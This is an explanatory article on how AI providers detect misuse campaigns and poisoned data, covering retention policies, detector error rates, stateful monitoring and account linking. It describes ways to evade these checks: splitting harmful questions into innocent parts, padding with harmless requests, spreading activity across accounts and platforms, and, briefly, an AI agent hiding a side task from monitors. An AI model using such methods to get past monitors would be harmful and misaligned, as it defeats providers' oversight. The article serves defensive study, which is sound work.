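# Detecting persistent attackers and poisoned data in deployed AI systems

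## What providers are looking for and what they can see

Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid uses such as fraud and computer intrusion, and they monitor their services for people who break those rules. They also have to check the documents their models learn from during training and read once in service, because someone may have planted material there to change how a model behaves. In both cases, the provider has an incomplete record and must judge whether a suspicious item is isolated or part of a continuing effort.

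### Single acts and organised ones

Suppose a person asks a chatbot, once, to write an email that impersonates a bank. Nearly all the evidence is in that one request. A classifier (a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless) scores it, the chatbot refuses, and the person may never try again. This is one-off misuse, and the provider can deal with it without knowing who the person is.

A campaign is sustained activity by one actor or group towards one aim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which the operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to keep conversations going across thousands of invented personas. They worked through many throwaway organisations and through accounts held by their own employees. A friendly message to a stranger breaks no rule that a classifier could detect from the message alone. The fraud was visible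 in the number of personas, the fixed sequence of stages in each conversation, and the common ownership of the accounts.

Planted text shows the same contrast. One web page with a false claim about a medicine is probably a mistake. If several hundred pages make the same false claim, go online in the same week under unrelated site names and repeat the same odd phrase, somebody probably wrote them for AI systems to collect or retrieve. Any one of those pages, read alone, may still look just like a mistake.

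### Two routes into a system

An attacker can use an AI system directly or work through its data. Direct users send requests to get help with a crime, learn what the safeguards block, or collect answers in bulk to train a rival model. An attacker who works through data may never send a request, which leaves the provider with no sign-up form or payment to examine, only a document and whatever it knows about the document's origin.

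Data enters at several points, and they differ in who can write to them and how long the effect lasts.

- **Pre-training text** is the very large body of writing, much of it from the web, from which a model first learns. Anyone who can publish a page can try to contribute. The effect may appear months later, in every copy of the model.
- **Fine-tuning examples** are smaller sets of sample requests and answers that adjust a finished model. Developers write their own, and customers may supply theirs. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, reserves a model that a customer has fine-tuned for that customer's use, which limits how far a bad example can spread.
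- **User feedback** means the ratings and corrections that people give to answers, where a developer uses them for further training. The two routes meet here, since a group of accounts that rates answers in concert attacks the data by using the system.
- **Retrieved documents** are passages that a system fetches and adds to a request before the model answers, from a company's files or from a web address in the request. Many readers' answers can draw on one altered file for as long as it stays in the store.
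- **Tool results** are what comes back when a model runs a search, opens a mailbox or calls another company's software. The outside party controls the content and can change it between one call and the next.
- **Stored memory** consists of notes and message histories that a system keeps between sessions. An instruction that gets into memory can take effect long after the page it came from has gone.

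In data poisoning, attackers plant bad material in the pre-training text, fine-tuning examples or feedback that change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In indirect prompt injection, they hide instructions in retrieved documents, tool results or memory, which the model reads without its weights changing. A provider that finds a hidden instruction can delete the document containing it, but removing what the model has learned from poisoned data is much harder.

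### What the provider can observe

The table presents the record from the perspective of the model's developer. "Direct account" means a customer who deals with the developer under its ordinary terms.

| Point of observation | Direct account | Zero data retention | Through a proxy reseller | Through a cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Name, email, organisation, sometimes proof of identity | Same | The reseller's details, often false | Cloud company holds the customer's details |
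| Payment | Card or invoice | Same | Virtual or stolen cards | Cloud company bills the customer |
| Network address | The user's, or that of the customer's server | Same | The relay's, often a home connection | Cloud company holds it |
| Timestamps and volume | A full series for each account | Same | Many people's activity, mixed together | Cloud company holds them |
| Requests and answers | Text, commonly for 30 days | Checked in passing, then discarded | Text, without the person behind it | Cloud company may keep them; the developer's access varies |
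| Tool calls | The call and the text that returns to the model | Checked in passing, then discarded | What the reseller forwards | As for requests |
| Document sources | Uploaded files; web addresses when the provider runs the search | Some uploaded files remain | What the reseller forwards | Customer's files stay on the cloud platform |

How long a provider keeps its logs limits how far back it can look. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for customers of its API (the interface that other companies' programs use to call a model) for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the protection of its services requires it. The logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier outputs. If an actor returns every few months, a 30-day log will no longer hold the text from earlier visits, which survives only where somebody had already flagged it.

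Accurate sign-up and payment records can also mislead a provider. Anthropic reports that intruders stole an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer's program, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, these records described the customer whose key was stolen.

When an honest company builds a product on another company's model, the model's provider may see only its customer, the company, and none of the product's users. On Azure, Microsoft's standard abuse monitoring works at the level of the customer's resource (roughly, one installation of the service). A separate feature ranks individual users by how abusive they seem, but only if the customer includes user identifiers in its requests.

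### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the content of requests and answers. Businesses that handle medical files, bank records or legal papers want this, often because they have promised it to their own clients. OpenAI offers it to approved API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans never had it.

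Under this arrangement, OpenAI still sees and keeps more than its name suggests. Automated checks scan each request as it is processed, and OpenAI logs changes to users, keys and settings as before. Some features, including file uploads, fine-tuning jobs and saved conversations, still store data, which can stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

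A provider that discards each request after checking it can't compare requests with one another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. The provider can refuse most of these and still be unable to tell that they formed a series. Extortion and espionage raise the same problem on a larger scale, because attackers divide the work into tasks that each resemble ordinary research or administration.

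OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged every interaction individually, and that some serious risks appear only across several. Anthropic and OpenAI at first drew opposite conclusions from this, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described in August. Anthropic had imposed 30 days' retention in June for its most capable models, the Mythos and Fable series. OpenAI kept zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which the content stays either on infrastructure that the customer controls or on OpenAI's infrastructure under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions there, and OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert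 but never see the text.

Anthropic then moved towards a similar design. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, describes a system that stores data in the customer's own cloud account and automatically analyzes a rolling window of traffic. The customer's staff review the flags to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models* (updated November 2026).

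A bank whose key has leaked wants the flag and will act on it, but a customer that is itself the attacker would be receiving reports on its own conduct. A design that leaves review to the customer therefore depends heavily on selecting customers carefully beforehand. OpenAI's version also sends a signal to OpenAI, but its staff would have to decide on enforcement from only a category and a severity unless the customer chose to share more. Neither announcement includes a count of the campaigns found through retained data, so the case for retention rests so far on argument and selected examples.

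As of November 2026, OpenAI's documentation also allows the company to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer on particular models. It can do this, with written notice, where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag.

### Proxy resellers

A proxy reseller sells access to a model through accounts it controls, which hides the real user from the provider. Anthropic describes services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and that also sell access through stolen API keys. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. For accounts like these, nearly every entry in the upper half of the table describes a disguise rather than the real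 user. Several organisations may use the same reseller, so two accounts that a provider links correctly may have only the reseller in common.

Many of the people who buy this access are not attackers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial sellers that use their own credentials, do not disclose how they reach the model and serve regions the developer excludes. The addresses of these services appeared in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. The researchers attribute the demand to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions, and they decline to treat use of such a service alone as misconduct. A provider that treats every account behind a reseller as part of an attack will cut off some graduate students along with the attackers.

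In the same study, individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Eleven services used open-source software that manages keys, routes requests and retries them automatically. Such software can spread one buyer's session over several accounts. Some requests may never reach the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the sellers by comparing their answers with the advertised model's characteristic output, and 11 failed. A failed test does not prove that a different model answered, but if one did, the advertised model's developer has no record of the request.

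### Cloud platforms and models that others run

Large customers often reach a model through a cloud company. What the developer can see then depends on its contract with that company, and the terms differ between cloud companies.

On Azure, Microsoft does the monitoring, and prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also does not share the traffic it stores with the model's developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, except for customers with a temporary exemption, and for most OpenAI models it stores only what a classifier has flagged. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* requires customers using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to enable sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic. Anthropic describes the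 retained data as staying in Google's cloud, so it may have access to the data without receiving a copy.

An actor who splits work across a direct account, AWS and Google also splits the evidence, even without trying to hide it. Using a second developer's model splits it further. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that actors may use different models at different stages of the same operation.

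Even within a single cloud, what the provider logs can also depend on the customer's contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log prompts that its classifiers find suspicious and keep them for up to 90 days. Customers who have signed a Master Agreement, the negotiated form of contract, are exempt from this by default.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer sees none of the entries in the table. If someone runs a copy privately, there is no hosting company to monitor it either. A company that hosts the model for others could monitor its use, but doesn't have to do so in the same way. For example, AWS excludes OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from the retention rule that covers flagged traffic to OpenAI's other models.

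### How often a detector is wrong

A provider has to use what it can see to decide which accounts or documents deserve attention. A few measures describe how well a detector does this.

**Recall** is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are malicious before anyone applies a test. These are connected:

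precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When attackers are rare, even a detector with low error rates can flag mostly harmless accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, a base rate of 0.01%. Its detector has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 of the malicious accounts and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless accounts, or about 10,000. Only 900 of the roughly 10,900 flagged accounts are malicious, so precision is about 8%. A provider that banned every flagged account would ban about eleven harmless customers for each attacker.

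Precision is low because attackers are rare, not because the detector is poor. To raise precision to even 50% at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless accounts. The provider can instead apply the same detector to a group where attackers are more common, perhaps accounts that share a suspicious payment pattern. If one in ten accounts in that group is malicious, precision rises to 99%.

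Researchers often report a detector's performance as **AUC**, the chance that it scores a random malicious case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUC can still make many errors. Suppose the scores of harmless and malicious accounts form two bell curves of equal width, and AUC is 0.99. At 90% recall, the detector wrongly flags about 2.2% of harmless accounts. In the invented service, that is over 220,000 people, and precision is 0.4%.

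It also matters whether a detector's error rate is measured per request or per customer. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and errors are independent, an innocent customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A provider that suspended accounts at the first flag would mostly be suspending customers for heavy use.

Recall is the hardest of these figures to measure outside a test set. A provider can estimate precision by having people check a sample of the flagged accounts, but to measure recall it would need to know how many attackers it had missed.

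Filtering documents produces more false positives for each true detection than screening customers does, but the consequences are often milder. A filter with the same error rates, run over a billion pages of which 1,000 are planted, would discard about a million good pages to catch 900 bad ones. Few businesses could turn away that many legitimate customers for each attacker caught, but a developer with text to spare might accept losing the pages, provided they do not all concern one subject or come from one language.

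### From a flag to a decision

With 8% precision, a flagged account is probably harmless, but it is still far more likely than average to be malicious (about 800 times more likely in the invented service), so investigating further is sensible. At ten minutes each, the 10,900 flagged accounts would take one person about a year of full-time work to review, which explains why providers put a second automated stage before any human reader.

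Microsoft has published the steps it uses to detect abuse of OpenAI's models on Azure. Classifiers first score prompts and answers for harmful content and severity. A second system checks how often such content occurs in a customer's traffic and whether the behaviour seems intentional; repeated attempts to break the safeguards raise the score. Another AI model may then re-examine a sample of the flagged content, and authorised employees may review cases where the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension, except in severe or recurring cases.

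A second check helps only to the extent that it uses different information. If a second test had the same error rates as the first but made independent errors, running it on the flagged accounts would leave about 810 malicious and 10 harmless ones, a precision of nearly 99%. In practice the errors are correlated. Different classifiers will flag a security researcher who studies malware for the same reasons, and the evidence that clears the researcher usually comes from outside the text, such as an employer, a contract or a plausible reply to an email.

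Customers with sensitive data can apply to stop Microsoft from storing their content for human review. Automated checks continue, but Microsoft warns that its detection of abuse "may be less accurate" without human review. Microsoft also tells these customers to be ready to answer a notice of suspected abuse, since their explanation may be the only further evidence it gets.

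## Following one account over time

Stateful monitoring means judging a request together with earlier requests. Microsoft does a simple form of it when it counts how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic. Providers need stateful monitoring because of decomposition, in which an attacker splits a prohibited task into requests that each look acceptable.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many hunters and holidaymakers could ask questions like the last two.

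The same researchers tested how well Llama Guard 3, a ready-made classifier from Meta, could detect attacks from single prompts. On prompts produced by splitting up dangerous biology questions, its AUC was 0.60, not far above guessing. On jailbreaks, which use tricks of wording to get past a model's refusals, its AUC was 0.71. Training the classifier on examples of these attacks raised the figures to 0.76 and 0.89, but the split-up questions remained much harder to recognise one prompt at a time than jailbreaks.

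### From a request to an account

A stateful monitor gets from requests to a judgement on an account in five steps.

1. It scores each request for how harmful it looks, and often scores the answer too. Some useful scores need a history. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends measuring how closely a new request resembles ones the system has already refused, and how sharply the user's purpose shifts within a session.
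2. It stores the score under an account identifier, with the time and, if the customer's retention terms allow it, the text.
3. It combines the stored scores into one figure for the account.
4. It compares that figure with a threshold. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tie the threshold to the number of false alarms that human reviewers have time to check, and then look for the monitor that catches the most within that limit.
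5. A reviewer reads whatever the monitor kept and decides whether the account is breaking the rules.

Averaging message scores works badly because the average doesn't rise when suspicious messages repeat. If every message in a conversation scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 whether there are two messages or two hundred. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attack conversations. In five of them, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, yet the conversation scored between 0.3 and 0.5, well under the alarm level of 0.7. The paper instead proposes taking the highest single score and adding to it for repetition and for variety in the kinds of suspicious message. Nine conversations are too few to give an error rate, but the flaw in averaging follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the sample.

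Combining scores doesn't always add much. *HRGuard* (2026), a system for blocking manipulation in long conversations, got essentially the same results with a rule based on single messages as with one based on a cumulative score. The attackers' individual messages already scored well above the threshold. History is most useful when each request gives only weak evidence, as in decomposition.

### What to remember

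A provider can't have a capable model reread a customer's entire history at every request, because that would be expensive and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Brown and colleagues assume that about 30 prompts fit. The monitor therefore has to select which parts of the history to keep.

A rolling window keeps an account's most recent requests in order. It catches bursts of activity well, but each new request pushes an old one out. Harmless requests between attack attempts, whether made as cover or for ordinary work, will therefore push the evidence out of the window.

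A suspicion buffer keeps the requests with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are. This depends on harmful requests scoring higher, on average, than most harmless ones. A sub-question of a harmful task never enters the buffer if it looks more innocent than the customer's everyday questions. The buffer can also be unfair to heavy users because their false alarms accumulate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 3,000 harmless requests produce about 30 flags, enough to fill a 30-prompt buffer. Whoever judges the buffer therefore needs to know how many requests it was drawn from.

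A running summary is a number or short text that the system updates with each request. A common numerical form is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to conversations. For each message, the system takes a risk score, subtracts the usual score for harmless conversations and adds the result to a total that cannot fall below zero. The total stays near zero in a harmless conversation and climbs during an attack. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) describes an early application in medicine, which tracked whether the death rate among a surgeon's patients had risen above an acceptable level.

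The floor at zero matters when intruders steal a customer's key. Without the floor, years of honest use would build up a large negative total, and the intruders could do a lot of harm before the total reached the alarm level. Some systems also give older scores less weight; *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes one that does this within a conversation. The same design applied over months would favour an attacker who is willing to wait.

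| Method | What it keeps | Main weakness | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | The latest requests | Harmless requests push out older evidence | Recent text, in order |
| Buffer of suspicious requests | The highest-scoring requests of any age | Misses harmful requests that score low; fills up for heavy users | The worst examples, without their setting |
| Running summary | A total or a short description | Later harmless requests can lower the total | Little or nothing, unless the provider also kept text |

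### The first detectors

Researchers first developed stateful detection to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, pictures with small alterations that make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier has to find an alteration that works by trial and error, and the attacks of the time did this by sending long series of nearly identical pictures.

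Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used that repetition to detect attacks. Their detector saved each user's pictures for a limited period and measured the average distance from each new picture to its nearest neighbours among them. They trained a neural network to place pictures that look alike close together, so that the detector could still match a slightly rotated copy to the original. If the average distance was too small, the provider would cancel the account. They judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would need to open to succeed.

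They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures arriving in random order. Real customers don't upload pictures in random order, and someone who uploads ten photographs of the same dog is more likely to be flagged than that figure suggests. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) formally studied the trade-off between detecting more attacks and producing fewer false positives in this type of detector. Developers had mostly chosen the balance by hand.

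*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) sped up the search for near-duplicates by reducing each picture to a compact fingerprint. The system often detected an attack after a handful of queries, while the attack needed several thousand to succeed.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different attack, model extraction, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a copy. It examines the distances between one client's successive queries, which roughly followed a bell curve for ordinary clients. The extraction attacks known at the time distorted this curve because they relied on synthetic queries designed to extract information about the model. PRADA detected all of those attacks with no false positives, but *D-ADD* (2025) reports that it is insensitive to later ones such as KnockoffNets.

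Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that attackers could defeat such defences by adapting to them. Image researchers have continued to refine the approach, as in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). For language models, researchers have turned to running totals of risk, statistical comparisons of whole batches of traffic, and classifiers that read several requests together. Searching for near-duplicates still suits best-of-N jailbreaking, where the requests are variations on one prompt, but it suits decomposition poorly because the parts of a divided task may share few words.

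### Reading the most suspicious prompts together

To test detectors, Brown and colleagues first needed questions on which a strong model would give an attacker real help. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite items from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous versions. They kept a question only if several capable models agreed on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left fifty biology questions, about 1% of the candidates.

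A weak model then split each question into innocent-looking parts, sent them to a strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly because it refused nearly all of them. Splitting the questions raised this to 45%, and to about 51% with a model trained to do the splitting.

For the detection test, the researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 past prompts. A harmless user's prompts all came from splitting the original WMDP questions, which leading models answer without objection. A harmful user's history also included some prompts from the dangerous set. A trained version of Llama Guard scored every prompt, and a buffer kept the 30 with the highest scores, or all of them if the user had sent fewer than 30. A classifier then used the buffer to label the user as harmless or harmful.

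With the trained Llama Guard as the final judge, AUC rose from 0.76 on single prompts to 0.79 on buffers of thirty prompts. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model did better only on buffers, which suggests that its advantage came from using the connections between prompts.

An AUC of 0.86 is still far too low for a provider to ban people automatically. If the scores again form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC wrongly flags about 40% of harmless users when it catches 90% of malicious ones. If the provider sets a stricter threshold, so that only 0.1% of harmless users are wrongly flagged, the detector catches about 6% of malicious ones.

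Precision was also low when the researchers set the detectors to 90% recall. Judging prompts singly gave a precision of about 16% when one prompt in ten was harmful, and 0.3% when one in 1,000 was. With the buffer, precision stayed between 13% and 19% as harmful prompts became rarer, so more than four out of five flags were still wrong. (The columns headed "FPR" beside these figures contain one minus precision, not the false-positive rate.)

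The simulated harmless users ask long series of questions about hazardous biology. Few ordinary customers do this, so most real accounts would probably be easier to clear. But the simulation omits harmless users who would make the test harder, such as people who write thrillers, treat poisoning victims or paste the same document into twenty requests. The results help compare ways of keeping a history, but they are weak evidence of how many customers a real service would wrongly accuse.

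### Monitors that read as the conversation grows

A sequential monitor rereads a conversation from the beginning each time a new message arrives and assesses the requests together. Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a lightweight version for decomposition attacks. They built a test set, DecomposedHarm, by dividing harmful tasks into steps that look harmless, and people checked the results. According to Pramod and colleagues, the portion for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) has 582 harmful series of requests and 583 harmless ones. The harmful series run from three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label in each marks the request where the harmful goal first becomes achievable.

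The test counts an alarm as correct if it is raised at or before that request. This suits a defender who wants to stop a task before it is completed, but it also counts an alarm at the first message as correct, when there may be no sign of harm yet. Pramod and colleagues' own benchmark therefore scores when a monitor flags harm as well as whether it does. Chen and colleagues also found that inserting random harmless tasks made the harmful ones harder to recognise. Brown and colleagues found the same weakness with their simulated users.

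Such a monitor is kept light to limit computation. Rereading the whole conversation at each new message means processing 5,050 messages over a conversation of 100, while checking each message alone means processing 100. The difference is trivial for a series of seven requests. But rereading is impractical for an account that has been active for six months, so a sequential monitor needs one of the shorter forms of memory at that scale.

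Giving a monitor more text may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were simply given more of the history missed it, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

### Comparing a batch of traffic with normal traffic

Some campaigns may contain no harmful requests. Someone copying a model, for example, can ask thousands of harmless questions about medicine or grammar. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) therefore test whether a batch of incoming requests, called a traffic window, looks like a sample of the service's normal traffic, instead of scoring requests for harm.

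Their tool is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a statistic for judging whether two samples come from the same source. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) lists earlier uses in fields such as particle physics, and *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) had already applied it to each user's queries. A language model first turns every request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares requests in pairs:

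MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within normal traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same source, requests in the window resemble normal requests about as much as normal requests resemble one another. If every average similarity is 0.4, the result is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If the window instead holds a copier's questions, which resemble one another (0.6) more than they resemble normal traffic (0.3), the result is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4, even if no single request is odd.

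The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues repeatedly measured how much batches of normal traffic differed from each other by chance, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those differences. They tested 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, using windows of 1,500 requests. The detector flagged every window that consisted entirely of attack queries and 0.3% of the harmless windows. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59% of those in which 5% were. Another method caught 70.5% at the 5% level but also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows. PRADA, applied to text in its original form, flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers.

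Detection required large windows. In tests on five of the pairings, the detection rate at the 5% level was 74.4% with windows of 1,500 requests and 1.2% with windows of 100. An account that sends 50 requests a day takes 30 days to fill the larger window, which is as long as OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs.

The 0.3% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the harmless test windows came from the same collections of text as the "normal" traffic in each pairing, such as film reviews or news stories. An honest customer with an unusual job, such as a firm that translates patent applications, would differ from the provider's normal traffic for reasons unrelated to copying. MMD measures only the difference, so somebody still has to find the reason for it.

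The method also assumes that the provider's record of normal traffic is clean. When Liu and colleagues let attack queries make up 5% of that record, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows and caught only 0.3% of windows in which 5% of the queries were attacks. A provider that has unknowingly served a copier for a year may have such a record. Attackers who chose queries that looked more normal reduced detection by less in the one setting tested. Detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, and the copied model's accuracy dropped from 76% to 67%.

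### How flags change the odds

Suppose a hypothetical classifier flags 10% of requests in a campaign and 1% in ordinary use. Each flag on an account multiplies the odds of a campaign by 10, because flags are ten times as likely in a campaign. Each unflagged request multiplies the odds by about 0.91, because unflagged requests are slightly less likely in a campaign (90% against 99%).

new odds = old odds × 10^(number of flags) × 0.909^(number of unflagged requests)

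Suppose also that one account in 10,000 belongs to a campaign. A single flagged request raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.1%, so the account is still almost certainly harmless. With the same classifier, eight flags among 100 requests multiply the odds by about 15,600 and raise the probability to about 61%.

Under these assumptions, about 24 unflagged requests cancel one flag. If the same eight flags are spread over 200 requests, they multiply the odds by only 1.1. An account that behaved as the example assumes would need roughly 70 requests, on average, to raise its odds by a factor of 15,600. The odds rise faster when the gap between the two flag rates is wider. *SweepSketch* (2026), a detector for attacks on computer networks, adds up evidence in the same way, but its signal appears in about 90% of attack packets and 3.5% of harmless ones, and it can raise an alarm at the second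 packet.

A provider that recalculates the ratio after every request gives each harmless account many chances to cross the threshold by luck. A theorem about such ratios limits this risk, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses it to judge a model's work step by step. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the chance that a harmless case ever exceeds a threshold of 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. On a service with 10 million accounts, a threshold of 15,600 would then flag at most about 640 harmless ones on average. The guarantee weakens when developers have to estimate the ratio from data. It doesn't cover a CUSUM, because a total that keeps restarting from zero will eventually cross any fixed level if a harmless account stays open long enough.

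The calculation multiplies the evidence as though requests were independent, but they seldom are. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that what happens next in a stream of interactions may depend on what came before. A programmer repairing an antivirus tool might paste the same malware sample into eight requests in a row and get eight flags from one document. If those flags amount to one piece of evidence and the other 92 requests still count separately, the odds of a campaign fall to less than a six-hundredth of their starting value, whereas counting all eight flags separately raises the odds.

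A provider can test whether false flags are independent across requests by counting the harmless accounts that collect eight or more flags in their first 100 requests. If the flags are independent, only about 80 harmless accounts out of 10 million would do so. If reviewers find thousands, the flags are not independent, and the provider should measure how often whole accounts or sessions look suspicious instead of multiplying the probabilities for individual requests.

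The calculation allows for only two kinds of customer, so security researchers make it wrong even when their requests are independent. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a professional malware researcher whose requests also attract flags 10% of the time. There are then ten researchers for every campaign, and eight flags in 100 requests mean a 9% chance of a campaign, not 61%. More flags rule out ordinary customers but can't separate researchers from attackers, so the probability never rises above one in eleven.

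Safety testers are even harder to distinguish from attackers. They are paid to send prohibited requests and to rephrase those that a model refuses, so half of their requests might be flagged. Each further flag would then multiply the odds that an account belongs to a tester rather than a campaign by five, yet a score that rises with every flag would put testers at the top of the list. A provider can register testers in advance and judge them separately, as long as it confirms their identities by some means other than their prompts.

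The 10% rate is also an assumption about the attacker. If decomposition lowers it to 2%, a flag only doubles the odds. Raising the odds by a factor of 15,600 then takes about 2,500 requests on average instead of 70. An attacker who divides those requests among 50 accounts leaves about one flag on each. For this reason, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes examining many accounts together.

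## Linking accounts run by the same actor

Account linking means inferring from shared evidence that the same actor runs several accounts. Even a provider that keeps detailed records of each account won't see a campaign that an attacker has spread over many accounts until it links those accounts.

Evidence that one actor runs several accounts comes from payments, network addresses and sign-up records, and from the wording, subject and timing of requests. All of it also links people who have done nothing wrong, because colleagues, classmates and users of the same software share many of these details.

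Coincidences are a problem because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing some detail, about 50 million pairs will share it by chance. Requiring a second detail with the same odds would cut that to about 50 pairs if the two details were independent, but they often aren't. Employees of one firm may share a payment card, an office network and a sign-up week simply because they work together.

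### Payment, network and registration

When several accounts use one payment card, that is good evidence that the same party pays for them, but weaker evidence that the same party sends the requests. A company may use one card to pay for a separate account and key for each of its products, and a consultancy may pay for accounts that its clients use. Different cards are even weaker evidence that accounts belong to different actors, because one buyer can obtain many virtual card numbers, as proxy resellers do.

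A shared network address shows that requests left through the same connection. Universities and mobile operators can route thousands of people through a few addresses. Addresses also change hands, so two accounts that used one home address a month apart may belong to strangers. The evidence of a single actor is stronger if ten accounts repeatedly move from one address to another within the same hour, although a team on a company's private network might do this too.

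Sign-up records hold names, email addresses, dates and sometimes device details. If forty accounts open within ten minutes with email addresses that follow one pattern, one person or script probably created them. The accounts may still be legitimate, such as those created by a teacher preparing for a workshop or an IT department setting up new staff. Sign-up records can also become outdated, because the owner may have since sold the account or had it stolen.

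Chaining links makes these errors worse. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a campus network with C, a system that groups all linked accounts will put A and C together even though they share no details. One large network can merge thousands of customers this way, and a ban on the group would hit all of them. A provider can limit the damage by giving a shared detail less weight the more accounts have it, so that a card on three accounts counts far more than an address on 3,000.

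### Wording

If the same long and unusual instruction appears word for word in many accounts, those accounts probably run the same software. In one large campaign to copy Claude, the accounts all used the same fixed prompt, which let Anthropic link them, as Khilar (2026) notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

Innocent, unrelated accounts can also send matching text because they use the same software template. A thousand online shops that install one customer-service plug-in will all send its instructions, and everyone who follows a popular programming tutorial starts from the same lines of text. The provider can search the web for the shared text and check how many otherwise unconnected accounts use it. The link is much stronger if the text is in no public source and appears only in accounts opened in the same fortnight. Even then, the match only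 links the accounts to the same program, which a freelancer may have written for several clients.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Accounts can also pursue the same aim without sharing any wording. To find them, a provider has to compare what requests are about across far more conversations than people could read.

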